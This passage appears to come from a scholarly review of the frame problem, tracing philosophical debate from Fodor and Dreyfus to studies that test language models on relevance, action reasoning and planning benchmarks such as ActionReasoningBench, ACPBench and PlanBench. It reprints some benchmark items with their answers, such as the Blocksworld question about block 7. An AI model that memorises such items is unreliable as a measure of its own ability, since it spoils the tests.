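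An agent therefore can't pick out some of its beliefs in advance and search only those, but if it searches all of them, it never acts. Fodor described the frame problem as an engineer's view of "Hamlet's problem", the problem of when to stop thinking.

Computers can search enormous stores very fast, but this does not answer Fodor's question of how a mind works out what is relevant to the task at hand. Shanahan gives the example of a search engine that finds every web page containing both "banana" and "mandolin", among billions, in a fraction of a second. The example shows that a process can have access to everything and still be quick, but a person had to type the two words. The search engine did not work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant.

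Steven Pinker's *So How Does the Mind Work*, a reply to Fodor, objects to comparing the mind with science. Science is what a whole community has achieved over millennia, and one person's common sense is much more modest. If science is the wrong standard for the mind, the gap between human thought and computational models may be an illusion.

Drew McDermott similarly argued that people often overlook consequences they had all the information to foresee, as novice chess players do. Dennett agreed, and described people who plan how to move a piano, even walking the route first, and still get stuck. On this view, a robot that sometimes forgets the bomb is no worse than its designers. Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality describes such agents, which have limited time and memory and so use shortcuts and settle for a result that is good enough.

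Fodor answered that a shortcut separates what to consider from what to ignore, and that human fallibility does not explain how the two are separated. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, turns this into a dilemma. If an agent uses different shortcuts in different contexts, it must first recognise the context, which is the original problem. If it uses the same shortcut everywhere, there is no reason to expect what it ignores to be irrelevant.

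McDermott's point lowers the standard a theory has to meet, because nobody needs to build a robot that never overlooks anything. But most people who forget their keys would still notice a bomb on the wagon, and a theory of the mind has to explain that.

### A quarrel over the name

McDermott and Patrick Hayes also complained that the philosophers had changed the subject. Hayes wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas" (quoted in a footnote by Gryz). McCarthy's *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), which looks like a set of private notes, is friendlier. McCarthy wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he thought nonmonotonic reasoning had essentially solved, and to find a more descriptive name for the wider one. He liked McDermott's suggestion, "the prediction problem". He agreed with almost all the rest of Dennett's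 essay.

They were right about the name, since a designer can use successor state axioms without having any view on Hamlet's problem. Dennett had apologised to McCarthy and Hayes for taking over their term. He defended his use of it by arguing that a solution to the narrow problem might only move the difficulty elsewhere, and that the name would then better suit the difficulty that remained.

Lormand divides the wider problem into several. One is Dennett's question of how to ignore what is obviously irrelevant. Another, raised by the philosopher John Haugeland, is how to keep track of important side effects without constantly checking for them. A third is Fodor's worry about "kooky" concepts. Lormand considers all of them only superficially related to the original problem, but thinks a computational account of human thought has to deal with them somehow.

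### Fridgeons

Fodor's kooky concept is the "fridgeon". A particle is a fridgeon at a given time if and only if his fridge is on at that time. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon. This is a problem for the law of inertia, which assumes that a fluent keeps its value on the grounds that most things stay the same when somebody acts. If being a fridgeon counts as a property like any other, an ordinary action like switching off a fridge changes astronomically many things.

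The example causes no trouble in logic, as Shanahan points out. One definition is enough:

`fridgeon(x, s) ↔ particle(x) ∧ fridgeOn(s)`

The designer describes what the switch does to the fridge, and the facts about particles follow from that description. Fodor's point concerns the choice of predicates. Inertia is a good assumption for colours and places but a bad one for fridgeons, and the law of inertia does not specify which kind of predicate to use.

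The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the same difficulty for induction. He defined "grue" to apply to green things before some time t and to blue things after t. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally.

Gryz replies that Fodor did not need to invent a property, because the location of an elementary particle is a natural one and changes even more often than the fridge turns on and off. People ignore the particle's location because it is irrelevant to nearly everything they do. If so, choosing the right predicates is one more case of finding what is relevant.

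This reduction is convincing, and it shows a limit of the earlier tests. In the stories of the chair, the gun and the suitcase, a person chose a handful of fluents before the law of inertia could apply to them. When a test supplies the fluents, the agent doesn't have to do the part of the reasoning that selects them.

### Rules that need further rules

Suppose a designer tries to write rules for which effects of an action are relevant. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, the relevant effect might be that the cup can now be filled. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, the newly bare shelf under the cup matters more. To apply such rules, the robot needs to know which situation it is in.

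The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to an infinite regress. To pick out two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must have separated features such as hair from mere shadows, and those features stand out only in a broader context, such as a scene at home where one would expect people. The program has to recognise that context by its relevant features too, and so on. In Wheeler's reconstruction, the regress arises because such a program starts with items that have no significance of their own, so it needs further items to specify when they matter, and those need others in turn.

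Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who held that people meet things first as equipment for some purpose. Someone at a desk simply types, without first perceiving grey shapes and inferring a keyboard. Dreyfus considered this a skill that no list of facts can replace. He held that a person with a body and skills is always already in some situation and never has to work out its significance from nothing. On this view, the remedy is an agent that acts in the world without building representations of its context. Gryz compares this to the change from Ptolemy's astronomy to the heliocentric model, after which nobody had to explain the puzzling phases of Venus.

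Wheeler accepts much of this but finds it incomplete. He argues that cognitive scientists have no reason to give up their old approach until someone shows how a machine could be like that. He sees the beginning of an answer in situated robotics, where robots keep sensing their surroundings instead of relying on a detailed internal model.

His main example is a robot by Barbara Webb that imitates a female cricket looking for a mate. The cricket's eardrum nearer to a sound vibrates more strongly, and the cricket moves toward that side. Two nerve cells, one connected to each ear, link hearing to movement, and their timing matches the rhythm of the male's song. Sounds with the wrong rhythm don't drive the robot's motors, so it never has to dismiss them, whereas R2D1 examined each irrelevant implication in order to dismiss it.

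McCarthy's notes on Dennett contain a similar answer to a different regress. In a dialogue that Douglas Hofstadter retells, a tortoise asks Achilles to justify a rule of inference, then to justify the justification, and so on without end. McCarthy thought Achilles should have added that, whatever the justification, the way he is built causes him to use the rule. Dreyfus's regress of rules can likewise end in a mechanism that works without consulting a rule. Such a mechanism can still use representations, and Wheeler keeps some of them, as in his description of a robot that avoids obstacles by making a temporary map for its next movement.

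Wheeler himself separates acting well within a context from coping with an open-ended number of contexts. The cricket, however, illustrates only the first, because it has only one song to find. For the second, he proposes systems in which many parts continuously influence one another, but he does not explain how such a system would come to treat the outside temperature as important. Dreyfus was also dissatisfied with the robots of Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of the field, because they respond to fixed features of their surroundings and not to changes in what those features mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreyfus held that familiarity with the world lets people step back and figure out what is relevant, but he did not explain how they do it either.

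### Many specialists and one workspace

In 2005, Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars offered a more conventional remedy, which kept the information processing but changed how it was organised. In Baars's global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialist processes that work in parallel and a workspace that holds one overall state at a time. No central process decides what is relevant. Each specialist responds, or not, to what is in the workspace, and the workspace combines contributions from different specialists as its state changes.

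If R1 had such a design, the plan to pull out the wagon would reach all the specialists at once. One that dealt with explosives could respond, while one that dealt with wall colours would stay inactive. This is a good answer to R2D1's predicament, because the relevant specialist doesn't have to wait for the others, however many there are.

The theory answers Fodor less completely. A specialist in bombs will respond to a bomb, but the frost outside matters only to something that combines a fact about the weather with a fact about explosives, and the theory has to explain how the right specialist makes that connection. Dividing the work among specialists may well make the question easier, but each of them still needs some sensitivity to relevance.

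### What remains

Abandoning logic doesn't automatically solve the problem. Shanahan cites a 2010 article by Richard Samuels for the view that the problem arguably arises for neural networks too, although they don't store knowledge as sentences. He also refers readers to a 2013 article by Sheldon Chow in connection with Fodor's reply that shortcuts still need a principled boundary.

Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, restates the problem without mentioning logic. She asks how to design a machine that uses information to perform competently the tasks an intelligent agent can reliably do. She thinks the usual approach makes the problem insoluble because it looks for formal operations on symbols that mirror the relations between their meanings.

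Her example is the rule that people should bring a gift when a colleague invites them to dinner. The invitation may come by email or in conversation, in many different wordings, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. If the colleague is also a close friend, the same words may be a request for advice on how to invite somebody else, and a guest who buys a bottle on the way may mean to keep it. People follow the rule easily, but no fixed pattern of sounds and movements corresponds to it. Miracchi concludes that formal processes can imitate such behaviour only in narrow, controlled conditions.

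She does not conclude that the task is hopeless. An animal keeps its temperature steady through many mechanisms that compensate for one another, none of which amounts to temperature control by itself. Sensitivity to meaning may similarly come from computation, body and environment together. Her updated frame problem is how to organise these three to produce that sensitivity. She recommends starting with simple robots and working upward, and warns that this may not lead to a general theory.

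### Language models and context

A language model can now recognise the dinner invitation in almost any wording, although nobody wrote rules of relevance for it. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain how in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The model first turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers that doesn't yet depend on the context. At each layer of the network, a process called attention then updates every token's numbers with a weighted mixture of information from the others, and the weights reflect how relevant each is in that context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". The network learns how to set the weights from a vast amount of text.

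This makes a good case that language models answer Fodor. Any earlier word in the text in front of the model may affect how it treats a later one, so nothing in that text is excluded in advance. But a text of 1,000 tokens has at most a million pairs to weigh at each layer, and the number of layers is fixed, so a model can't get stuck like Hamlet while producing one word.

The mechanism also suggests an answer to Dreyfus. The numbers start out without context, as he said of a program's data, but each layer adds some context. The network doesn't need a further rule to choose the weights because, as McCarthy said of Achilles, it is built that way. The two dots and the face can support each other over several layers, so neither has to come first.

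Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common objection that the model only predicts the next word, because the objection confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. They also point out that developers train models further after the prediction stage. They report that leading models have matched or exceeded people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. A system that can do this probably picks out what is relevant in the questions.

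The opposing argument is that attention weights reflect what helped the model produce suitable text in training, which usually, but not necessarily, matches what matters to the task. A model may also fail to use a fact that is in its context. Wang and colleagues tested a model with its reasoning mode off, and it did poorly on long chains of consequences even when it had the user's full history.

A further doubt is whether models can handle unfamiliar situations. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptic who grants that models produce new text but holds that they succeed mainly on cases similar to their training examples. The sceptic's evidence is that a superficial change to a task can make performance collapse. Dennett had made much the same complaint about the "scripts" of the 1970s, which stored typical situations such as a visit to a restaurant. Programs that used scripts worked when events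 went as expected, but otherwise they behaved like insects following a fixed routine. Fodor's argument is about facts that nobody expected to matter, so success with familiar situations does not fully answer it.

Even complete success would not explain how Dennett's magician does the trick. A trained network shows that the trick is possible, but its builders can't tell how it works just by inspecting it. Millière and Buckner recommend changing a model's internal states and observing what happens to its behaviour, which could supply some of the explanation. Dennett introduced his cognitive wheels by observing that wheels are a triumph of engineering but hardly anything in nature has them, and an explanation of how a network works might likewise not hold for people.

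On balance, language models seriously weaken the claim that no mechanism could use an open-ended context in reasonable time. They weaken Fodor's claim about the classical theory less, because they do not work by applying rules to stored sentences. The result for Dreyfus is mixed, since the models support his doubts about rules of relevance but got this far without a body. Miracchi's prediction about narrow, controlled conditions has fared worse. How far the models' sensitivity extends is an experimental question.

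### Thirteen models on the way to the library

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test it directly. The prompt casts the model as a city guide and lists ten things that are going on:

- There is an old café on the street.
- A small car has broken down and is standing in the street.
- Children are playing in the square.
- The windows of a distant building suddenly start flashing.
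- It is sunny, with light rain expected in the afternoon.
- A shopping mall is giving away ice cream.
- An apartment building could collapse at any moment.
- Ambulances keep coming and going at a large hospital.
- Trains are late because of vehicle inspections.
- Mimosa is in full bloom in a park.

A user wants to go to the library. The model has to identify which information affects the route and which it can ignore, and suggest a way there. In the next part of the prompt, construction has closed the path near the café and the user also wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, so the model has to revise its plan.

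Oka ran the prompt five times on each of 13 models, one of which was a compressed version of another. ChatGPT-4o, one of the 13, graded the answers without seeing the models' names. It awarded up to ten points for each of six qualities, for a maximum of 60: selecting relevant information, building and updating a picture of the situation, logical consistency, adaptability, the quality of the route, and clarity.

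| Model | Mean score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 52–56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 47.0 | 43–49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 40–49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 38–44 |
| Phi-3 | 28.0 | 28 each time |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 20–33 |
| Phi-3, compressed | 19.0 | 19 each time |

The other six, all small models, averaged 10 or less, and some often gave no usable answer. Oka concluded that some commercial models were beginning to have a substantial ability, under limited conditions, to answer the frame problem.

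The grading is a weak point. ChatGPT-4o graded its own answers as well as those of the other models. The scores of Phi-3 and its compressed version differ by nine points, although Oka describes their answers as identical on the surface. Oka acknowledges that relying on a single model for grading needs checking and calls for human experts.

The prompt also has no correct answer to compare with, because it doesn't include the library's location or whether the café, the square or the unsafe building is on the way. A grader can judge whether a route sounds sensible but not whether it is the best one. The only fault ChatGPT-4o found in its own answers was that they treated the flashing windows differently between trials, and the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the windows matter.

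The task is also easier than Dennett's, because Oka gives the model only ten facts to sort. R2D1 was doing the same kind of sorting, and with ten facts it would have finished in time. The hard part of the relevance problem is narrowing everything one knows to a short list like this without being told that some of it matters.

A model may also have learned how to answer Oka's question from its training data. Dennett's essay and decades of discussion of it are on the web, along with plenty of advice about avoiding dangerous buildings and allowing for late trains, so a model could have learned what a good answer looks like without having seen Oka's prompt. Oka considered the test a pure measure of ability, free of prior knowledge, because the prompt contained no worked examples, but leaving out examples doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Oka's discussion of limitations does not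 cover this problem. Millière and Buckner warn that success on a test is only provisional evidence of the underlying ability, partly because similar material may have been in the training data.

In defence of the test, an assistant that works in text does its job by answering well, just as a guide does by giving good directions. A good answer is reasonable evidence that the better models can sort a short list sensibly and adjust to new information, but poor evidence that they would think of the unsafe building if nobody had asked what was relevant.

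A stronger test would include the important fact in a long description, ask only for a plan, and check whether the plan takes the fact into account. It would also use pairs of descriptions that differ in one detail, in line with Millière and Buckner's advice to use new material and controlled conditions. A first pair could be two versions of Dennett's story, one with the battery and the bomb both on the wagon and one with the bomb on the floor. A model that had only memorized the story would avoid pulling out the wagon in both versions.

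## Blocks and trucks: testing language models on described actions

Tests built from planning problems have correct answers, unlike Oka's question about the library, because a program can compute what is true after each action. Researchers take a small world written in PDDL, usually from a past planning competition, and translate it into English. A language model reads the starting state and what each action requires and changes, then answers questions about a sequence of actions or writes its own plan. In 2024 even the leading models made many mistakes on such tests. The best models have since caught up with specialised planning programs.

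### A question about one block

Blocksworld, the oldest of these worlds, has a table, some blocks and a hand that moves one block at a time. Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024), in *ActionReasoningBench*, print an item with these rules, reworded here:

- An empty hand can take a clear block from the table or from the top of another block. It then holds that block.
- The hand can put a held block on the table or on a clear block.
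- A block is clear if nothing is on it and the hand isn't holding it.
- A block is stable if it is clear and on the table.
- A block can be painted if it is stable and the hand is empty.
- A block is on display if it can be painted and nothing is on it.
- No block is in two places at once.

At the start, block 3 is on block 7, which is on block 6, which is on the table. A second tower has block 5 on block 4 on block 1, and block 2 stands alone. The hand is empty. It then takes block 3 off block 7. What is now true of block 7, including negative facts?

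Block 7 is still on block 6, so it is not on the table or on any other block. It is clear, because only block 3 was on it. It is not stable, so it can't be painted and isn't on display, and the hand isn't holding it.

The item tests both the law of inertia (block 7 stays on block 6) and an indirect effect (block 7 becomes clear although nobody touched it). The answer must also include negative facts.

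### The picture in 2024

Handa and colleagues used eight worlds from planning competitions held between 1998 and 2014. In one, trucks and hoists move crates between depots, and in another, satellites turn and take pictures. A planner supplied the action sequences, and an answer set solver worked out the state after every action. The test set has 3,498 questions about sequences of 1, 10 or 19 actions. Of these, 2,195 are true-or-false questions and the rest need a free answer. The average scores were:

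| Question type | What the model has to work out | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent tracking | The facts about one object after the actions | 73.55 |
| State tracking | All the facts after the actions | 65.63 |
| Effects of actions | What one further action changes | 62.38 |
| Action executability | Which actions are possible, or which is the first impossible one | 58.73 |
| Composite questions | Several of these combined | 51.19 |
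| Numerical questions | How many facts or actions of some kind there are | 33.16 |

Guessing would get half the true-or-false questions right, so the lower averages are poor. GPT-4o correctly answered only about one in ten numerical questions with free-form answers, even after a single action. Handa and colleagues point out that language models of the time were bad at counting, so this row may be a poor measure of reasoning about action and change.

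GPT-4o's average score on free answers fell only slightly as the action sequences grew longer, from 60.3 per cent for one action to 56.8 per cent for 19. Its score on fluent tracking fell more, from 88.5 to 67.4 per cent.

Another result, which bears more directly on the frame problem, concerns facts that never change, such as which places a road connects. On true-or-false questions about these, Llama-3.1-70B scored 80 per cent after one action and 67.5 per cent after 19, while its score on fluents that actions change directly stayed at about 75. Handa and colleagues suggest that models overlook permanent facts in long sequences because no action mentions them. The standard errors are around seven points, so the result is only weak evidence, but it is what one would expect of a reasoner that tracks changes and forgets what stays the same. Models also did about 12 points worse on questions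 about negative facts.

### Effects that no action lists

For a smaller set of questions, Handa and colleagues added laws like those about stable and paintable blocks, with chains of dependence up to four levels deep, so a model has to derive part of each action's effect. GPT-4o got none of the free-answer questions right. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, got 18.4 per cent right, or seven out of 38.

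These figures understate the models' ability, because a free answer may have to list every fact about seven or more blocks, and one wrong or missing fact makes the whole answer wrong. On true-or-false questions about the same kind of effect, GPT-4o scored between 57 and 81 per cent, depending on the length of the sequence, and o1-preview between 71 and 86.

In one item, a tower has block 9 on block 8 on block 1 on block 7, and the hand removes block 9. In its printed answer, o1-preview wrongly said that block 7 was now clear, because no block was "explicitly on top of it after the action". Block 1 was on block 7 at the start, and nobody had moved it. The question tests ramifications, but this is a failure of inertia, because the model applied the law about clear blocks to a state that was missing an unchanged fact. In another item, GPT-4o listed block 1 as being on block 4 and, a few lines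 later, block 4 as clear and stable.

GPT-4o often failed to mention the fluents that Handa and colleagues had invented for the study. They suspect that it was trained on the standard versions of these worlds and reproduced the effects it had learned from them.

### TRAC and ACPBench

ActionReasoningBench came between two other tests of the same kind. TRAC, which Weinan He and colleagues published in 2023, uses only Blocksworld, short sequences and true-or-false questions. It soon became too easy, with GPT-4o scoring between 89 and 97 per cent on questions about the resulting state, whether an action is possible and whether a plan works.

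*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) covers 13 worlds, including one made up for the benchmark in which people can only swap possessions. In one example, Zoe has a guitar and Dave has ice skates, and the model must judge whether they can trade one for the other. They can, because each has what the trade requires. Other questions are about whether a fact could ever become true, or whether every successful plan must make it true at some point. On the multiple-choice version, GPT-4o averaged 78.4 per cent and o1-preview 87.3 per cent. Both did worst at judging whether a sequence of actions is a valid plan, scoring 52.5 and 63.1 per cent respectively.

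*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), a later version by the same group, replaces the answer choices with open questions. In the conference version, Kokel et al. (2026) reported that nearly all the models they tested scored below 65 per cent and could not reliably identify which actions were possible in a given state.

### ProRAC: one call for each action

In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) asked whether models would do better with less information to process at once. Their method is progression, with a language model updating the state. A first call extracts the starting state, the actions and the question. For each action, the model gets only the current state, that action and a description of the world. It checks that the action is possible and writes out the new state of every object. The last call compares the question with the final state.

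In one example, truck 2 drives from depot 1 to depot 0. The question is whether a list of negative statements is true, beginning with "crate 0 is not clear". The model copies out the state, changing only truck 2's location. Crate 0 is still clear, so the answer is "false".

The table gives some of the largest gains and losses on ActionReasoningBench. (Mystery is a world of vehicles with limited fuel, and in Visitall a robot has to visit every place on a grid.)

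| World and question type | Model | Asked directly (%) | With ProRAC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery, effects | DeepSeek-V3 | 52.2 | 100 |
| Mystery, effects | GPT-4o | 45.5 | 91.3 |
| Depots, state tracking | GPT-4o | 73.7 | 94.7 |
| Visitall, state tracking | GPT-4o | 80.0 | 53.3 |
| Grippers, effects | GPT-4o-mini | 84.6 | 59.6 |

On TRAC, all three models reached 100 per cent with ProRAC. The method failed in Visitall, probably because the starting state lists every connection between places and the model has to copy this long list correctly at each step. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, often did worse with ProRAC than without it. An error in one state carries over to all later states, so the method helps only models that rarely make a mistake in a single step.

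Progression accounts for only part of the gain, because Wu and Liu also gave the model handwritten descriptions and worked examples. With two worked examples and no ProRAC, DeepSeek-V3 already scored 91.3 per cent on the effects questions in Mystery.

While checking the answers, Wu and Liu found that some of the benchmark's labels were wrong. In one item, a hoist drops a crate it isn't holding, yet the whole sequence is labeled possible. They corrected the errors they found but could not check every item, so small differences between scores on this benchmark mean little.

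They sorted the models' mistakes under the three classical problems. A model made a frame error when it changed the state of an object unrelated to the action, or failed to change the state of a related one. It made a ramification error when, for example, it noticed that a block was now on the table but not that the block it had been sitting on was now clear. It made a qualification error when it ignored the fact that a precondition was satisfied or added preconditions of its own.

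The labels fit some errors better than others. A model that predicts a change in an unrelated object has clearly violated inertia, but one that predicts no change in a related object has missed an effect. The example of the block that becomes clear depends on how the world is formalized. In the standard PDDL version of Blocksworld, the operator for unstacking lists "the lower block is clear" among its effects, so a model that misses it has overlooked a stated effect. The third label fits least well, because the list of preconditions in these worlds is short and complete. A model that adds a precondition is wrong only because the test is defined so that nothing else can go wrong.

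### Later scores

In 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, ran ACPBench Hard on newer models with openly available weights. The largest have 27 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading commercial systems, so the scores show where models of this size have trouble and not what the best models can do. Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning step by step, scored:

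| Task | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a sequence of actions is a valid plan | 93.1 |
| Giving the changes an action makes (progression) | 76.2 |
| Questions about which facts can ever become true | 56.9 |
| Finding facts that every plan must make true at some point | 53.8 |
| Listing the actions that are possible now | 39.2 |
| Questions about which actions can ever become possible | 6.9 |

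Huang and colleagues asked whether one planning ability could explain such uneven results. They compared statistical models of the kind used to analyse school examinations, in which each question has a difficulty and each language model an ability. The best account had two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and two difficulties for each question, b₁ and b₂:

`P(right answer) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)`

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. The first ability, which matters most for working out what an action does and whether a plan is valid, rose clearly with model size and with longer reasoning. The second, which matters for surveying everything that could ever happen, hardly rose. If this holds more widely, tracking the effects of actions is the part of planning that improves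 as models grow.

A further experiment suggests that models sometimes represent the right state internally but don't use it when they answer. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the Qwen models' internal activity to tell whether a proposed answer was correct. On progression questions the classifier was right 88 per cent of the time, and in 45 per cent of all cases the classifier was right and the model's own verdict was wrong.

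### How the planning results reversed

Making a plan is harder than following one, because the model has to choose the actions as well as work out their effects. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) worried that models might seem to plan when they were only recalling plans from their training text, so *PlanBench* uses formal problems whose solutions a program can check.

In one test item, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan takes four steps: take yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on red. After putting yellow down, GPT-4 also took red off blue and put that down before moving orange. Its six-step plan counted as a success because any plan that works is acceptable in this part of the test.

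PlanBench has eight kinds of task, including finding an optimal plan, explaining why a plan fails and replanning after an unexpected change. It also has disguised versions of its worlds, with misleading words or random strings in place of the usual names. The names make no difference to a conventional planner, so a model that does worse on a disguised problem was relying on what the words mean. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the models of the time, including GPT-4, performed poorly on many of the tasks, and researchers argued in a series of later studies that language models cannot plan.

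Some recent models can solve nearly all the problems in parts of PlanBench. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report that Gemini-3-flash, working alone, solved about 97 per cent of the problems in "Mystery Blocksworld", one of the disguised versions. GPT-5.4, also working alone, solved 33 per cent. But the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77 per cent over four PlanBench worlds in which GPT-5.4 averaged 28, so GPT-5.4's low scores probably reflect something about how the model was run or graded. When GPT-5.4 instead translated the problems into PDDL and left the search to a planner, it solved every problem in three of the four worlds.

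The most demanding comparison is by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They gave language models and conventional planners the same 360 problems, 45 in each of eight worlds from the 2023 planning competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks, solved 234. When all names were replaced by random strings, Gemini solved 231.

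PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. This evaluation included problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator carrying passengers.

### Controls and recognised worlds

Corrêa and colleagues generated new problems so that no model could have seen the solutions. Each model had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write a planner and run it. The prompt contained the PDDL files, a short checklist and two examples from other worlds. The program VAL checked every plan step by step and rejected any with an impossible action or an unmet goal. The planners had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory for each problem.

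The comparison across generations of GPT uses the same problems:

| Model | Solved, normal names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |

The version of GPT-5 in this test dates from August 2025, only four months after the version of GPT-4.1. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's much better results to its training on problems that require reasoning. When the names were scrambled, GPT-4.1 solved none of the problems, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer than before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved under 6 per cent fewer. The newer models therefore depend less on familiar words, as well as failing less often.

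Scrambled names don't fully disguise a world, however. Gemini's visible reasoning shows that it often identified a world from its structure alone, such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. It could then have used strategies it had learned for that puzzle. It consistently identified four of the worlds and never identified the other four.

| World | Recognised when scrambled | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, scrambled |
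|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | yes | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile (robots painting tiles) | yes | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | yes | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | yes | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches and allergies) | no | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | no | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | no | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | no | 30 | 45 | 44 |

Scrambling led Gemini to solve seven fewer problems both in the worlds it recognised and in those it did not. If its results depended mainly on recognition, scrambling should have hurt much more in the worlds it failed to recognise. A model may recognise a world without writing this down, and the two groups differ in other ways, but the table does not support the idea that Gemini was mainly recalling known puzzles.

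Gemini's lead over the planners is less secure. Scrambling names can hardly make a problem easier, yet Gemini solved four more Transport problems with scrambled names, and the earlier Gemini 3 Pro solved four more in Blocksworld. Each problem was attempted only once, so differences this small are probably chance, and a lead of 11 problems in 360 is not much larger. The planners were also far ahead in Rovers and Miconic, and they ran on a single processor core, often for seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. The safest conclusion is that the best model drew level with the planners, which still completely reverses the earlier verdict.

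### What the notation supplies

A sceptic can accept these results and still argue that they have little to do with the frame problem. PDDL lists what an action changes and, by convention, leaves everything else unchanged. That convention already solves the frame problem for the model, so on this view success shows only that the model can track state and search.

The sceptic is right about what the notation supplies. Kokel and colleagues state the convention when they describe ACPBench's progression questions: "Everything else remains unchanged." The files also settle the neighbouring problems. Each action has a complete list of preconditions, so hoists never jam. In the standard files, indirect effects are either listed as effects, like the lower block's becoming clear, or absent because the designer, not the model, chose fluents that avoid them. In the depots domain, for example, a crate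 on a truck has no location of its own and is just "in" the truck, so driving the truck moves the crate without changing any fact about the crate.

Suppose a spoon is in a cup in a cupboard, and a PDDL file's operator for moving the cup changes only the cup's location. After the move, the spoon is by definition still in the cupboard. A language model that planned to fetch the spoon from the cup's new location would be right about real cups, but VAL would reject its plan. A model's knowledge of real objects can help it in these tests only where that knowledge agrees with the designer's description.

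When the names are scrambled and an action is called by a random string, nobody can know from experience what it changes. Gemini's 231 solved problems are therefore strong evidence that it can apply the effects it is given, but no evidence that it could have supplied those effects itself.

McCarthy and Hayes's Missouri program was given its proofs, so it tested only whether its facts were adequate. A planning test gives the model all the facts and tests whether it can reason from them to a plan.

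But the sceptic gives newer models too little credit for keeping track of unchanged facts, which they now do reliably and which PDDL doesn't do for them. PDDL solves the representational side of the frame problem but not McDermott's computational side, most of which STRIPS left to its database. A language model working without tools has no such database, so it has to write the unchanged facts down again or work them out from the starting state and the actions so far. The convention entails that block 1 is still on block 7, but o1-preview lost that fact after a single action. Long valid plans depend on many such facts, because each step's preconditions must be true when its turn comes.

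It is harder to tell how much of the state the models track. VAL checks only the plan, and some strategies can reduce how much a model has to remember. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table first, which makes the state trivial, and then built the goal from there. Answers to direct questions about the state, like those in ActionReasoningBench, are better evidence, but Corrêa and colleagues did not ask any.

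The English versions also require slightly more of the model than the PDDL files do. PlanBench's rules state what happens to the block in the hand, but not that the other blocks stay where they are. The model has to treat the other blocks as unmoved, as any human reader would. This is a commonsense use of the law of inertia, but an easy one, because the law has no unstated exceptions in these worlds.

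Language models have had mixed results when writing the description themselves. La Malfa and colleagues' near-perfect scores came from models that wrote the PDDL and passed it to a planner. In Huang and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-27B's score on progression questions fell from 76 to 13 per cent when it had to write a program that encoded the world and listed its possible states, often because it encoded the world wrongly. Whenever its program listed the states correctly, all its answers were right, so encoding the world was harder for this model than reasoning about it.

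Even there, the model was translating a text that already stated the effects of each action. A test of whether it can predict what an action changes and what stays the same must withhold those effects and compare the model's prediction with what happens in a system that runs independently of any description, such as a computer program.

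## Scratch programs: predicting what one action changes

Scratch is a programming environment for making games and animations by stacking blocks of code. A Scratch project is a small world that runs without anyone having to describe it, so a computer can press a key in it and record exactly what changes. *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses such projects to test whether language models can predict those changes. The effects of an action come from several scripts running together, rather than from a list like the one in a PDDL file. Most of the tests don't show the model the scripts.

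### One press of a key

Their example is a game in which the player moves a basket to catch falling apples. The right arrow key moves the basket 40 steps, but the edge of the stage stops it at x = 240. When an apple touches the basket, the apple disappears, the score goes up by 1, and a penguin changes costume. At ten points, a new level begins and the apples fall faster.

Suppose the basket is at x = 208, the score is 7 and the player presses the right arrow once. The basket stops at x = 240 and touches an apple, which disappears. The score becomes 8 and the penguin changes costume. The program stores its state in 496 fields, such as the score and the basket's position. Six of them change, and the other 490 keep their values.

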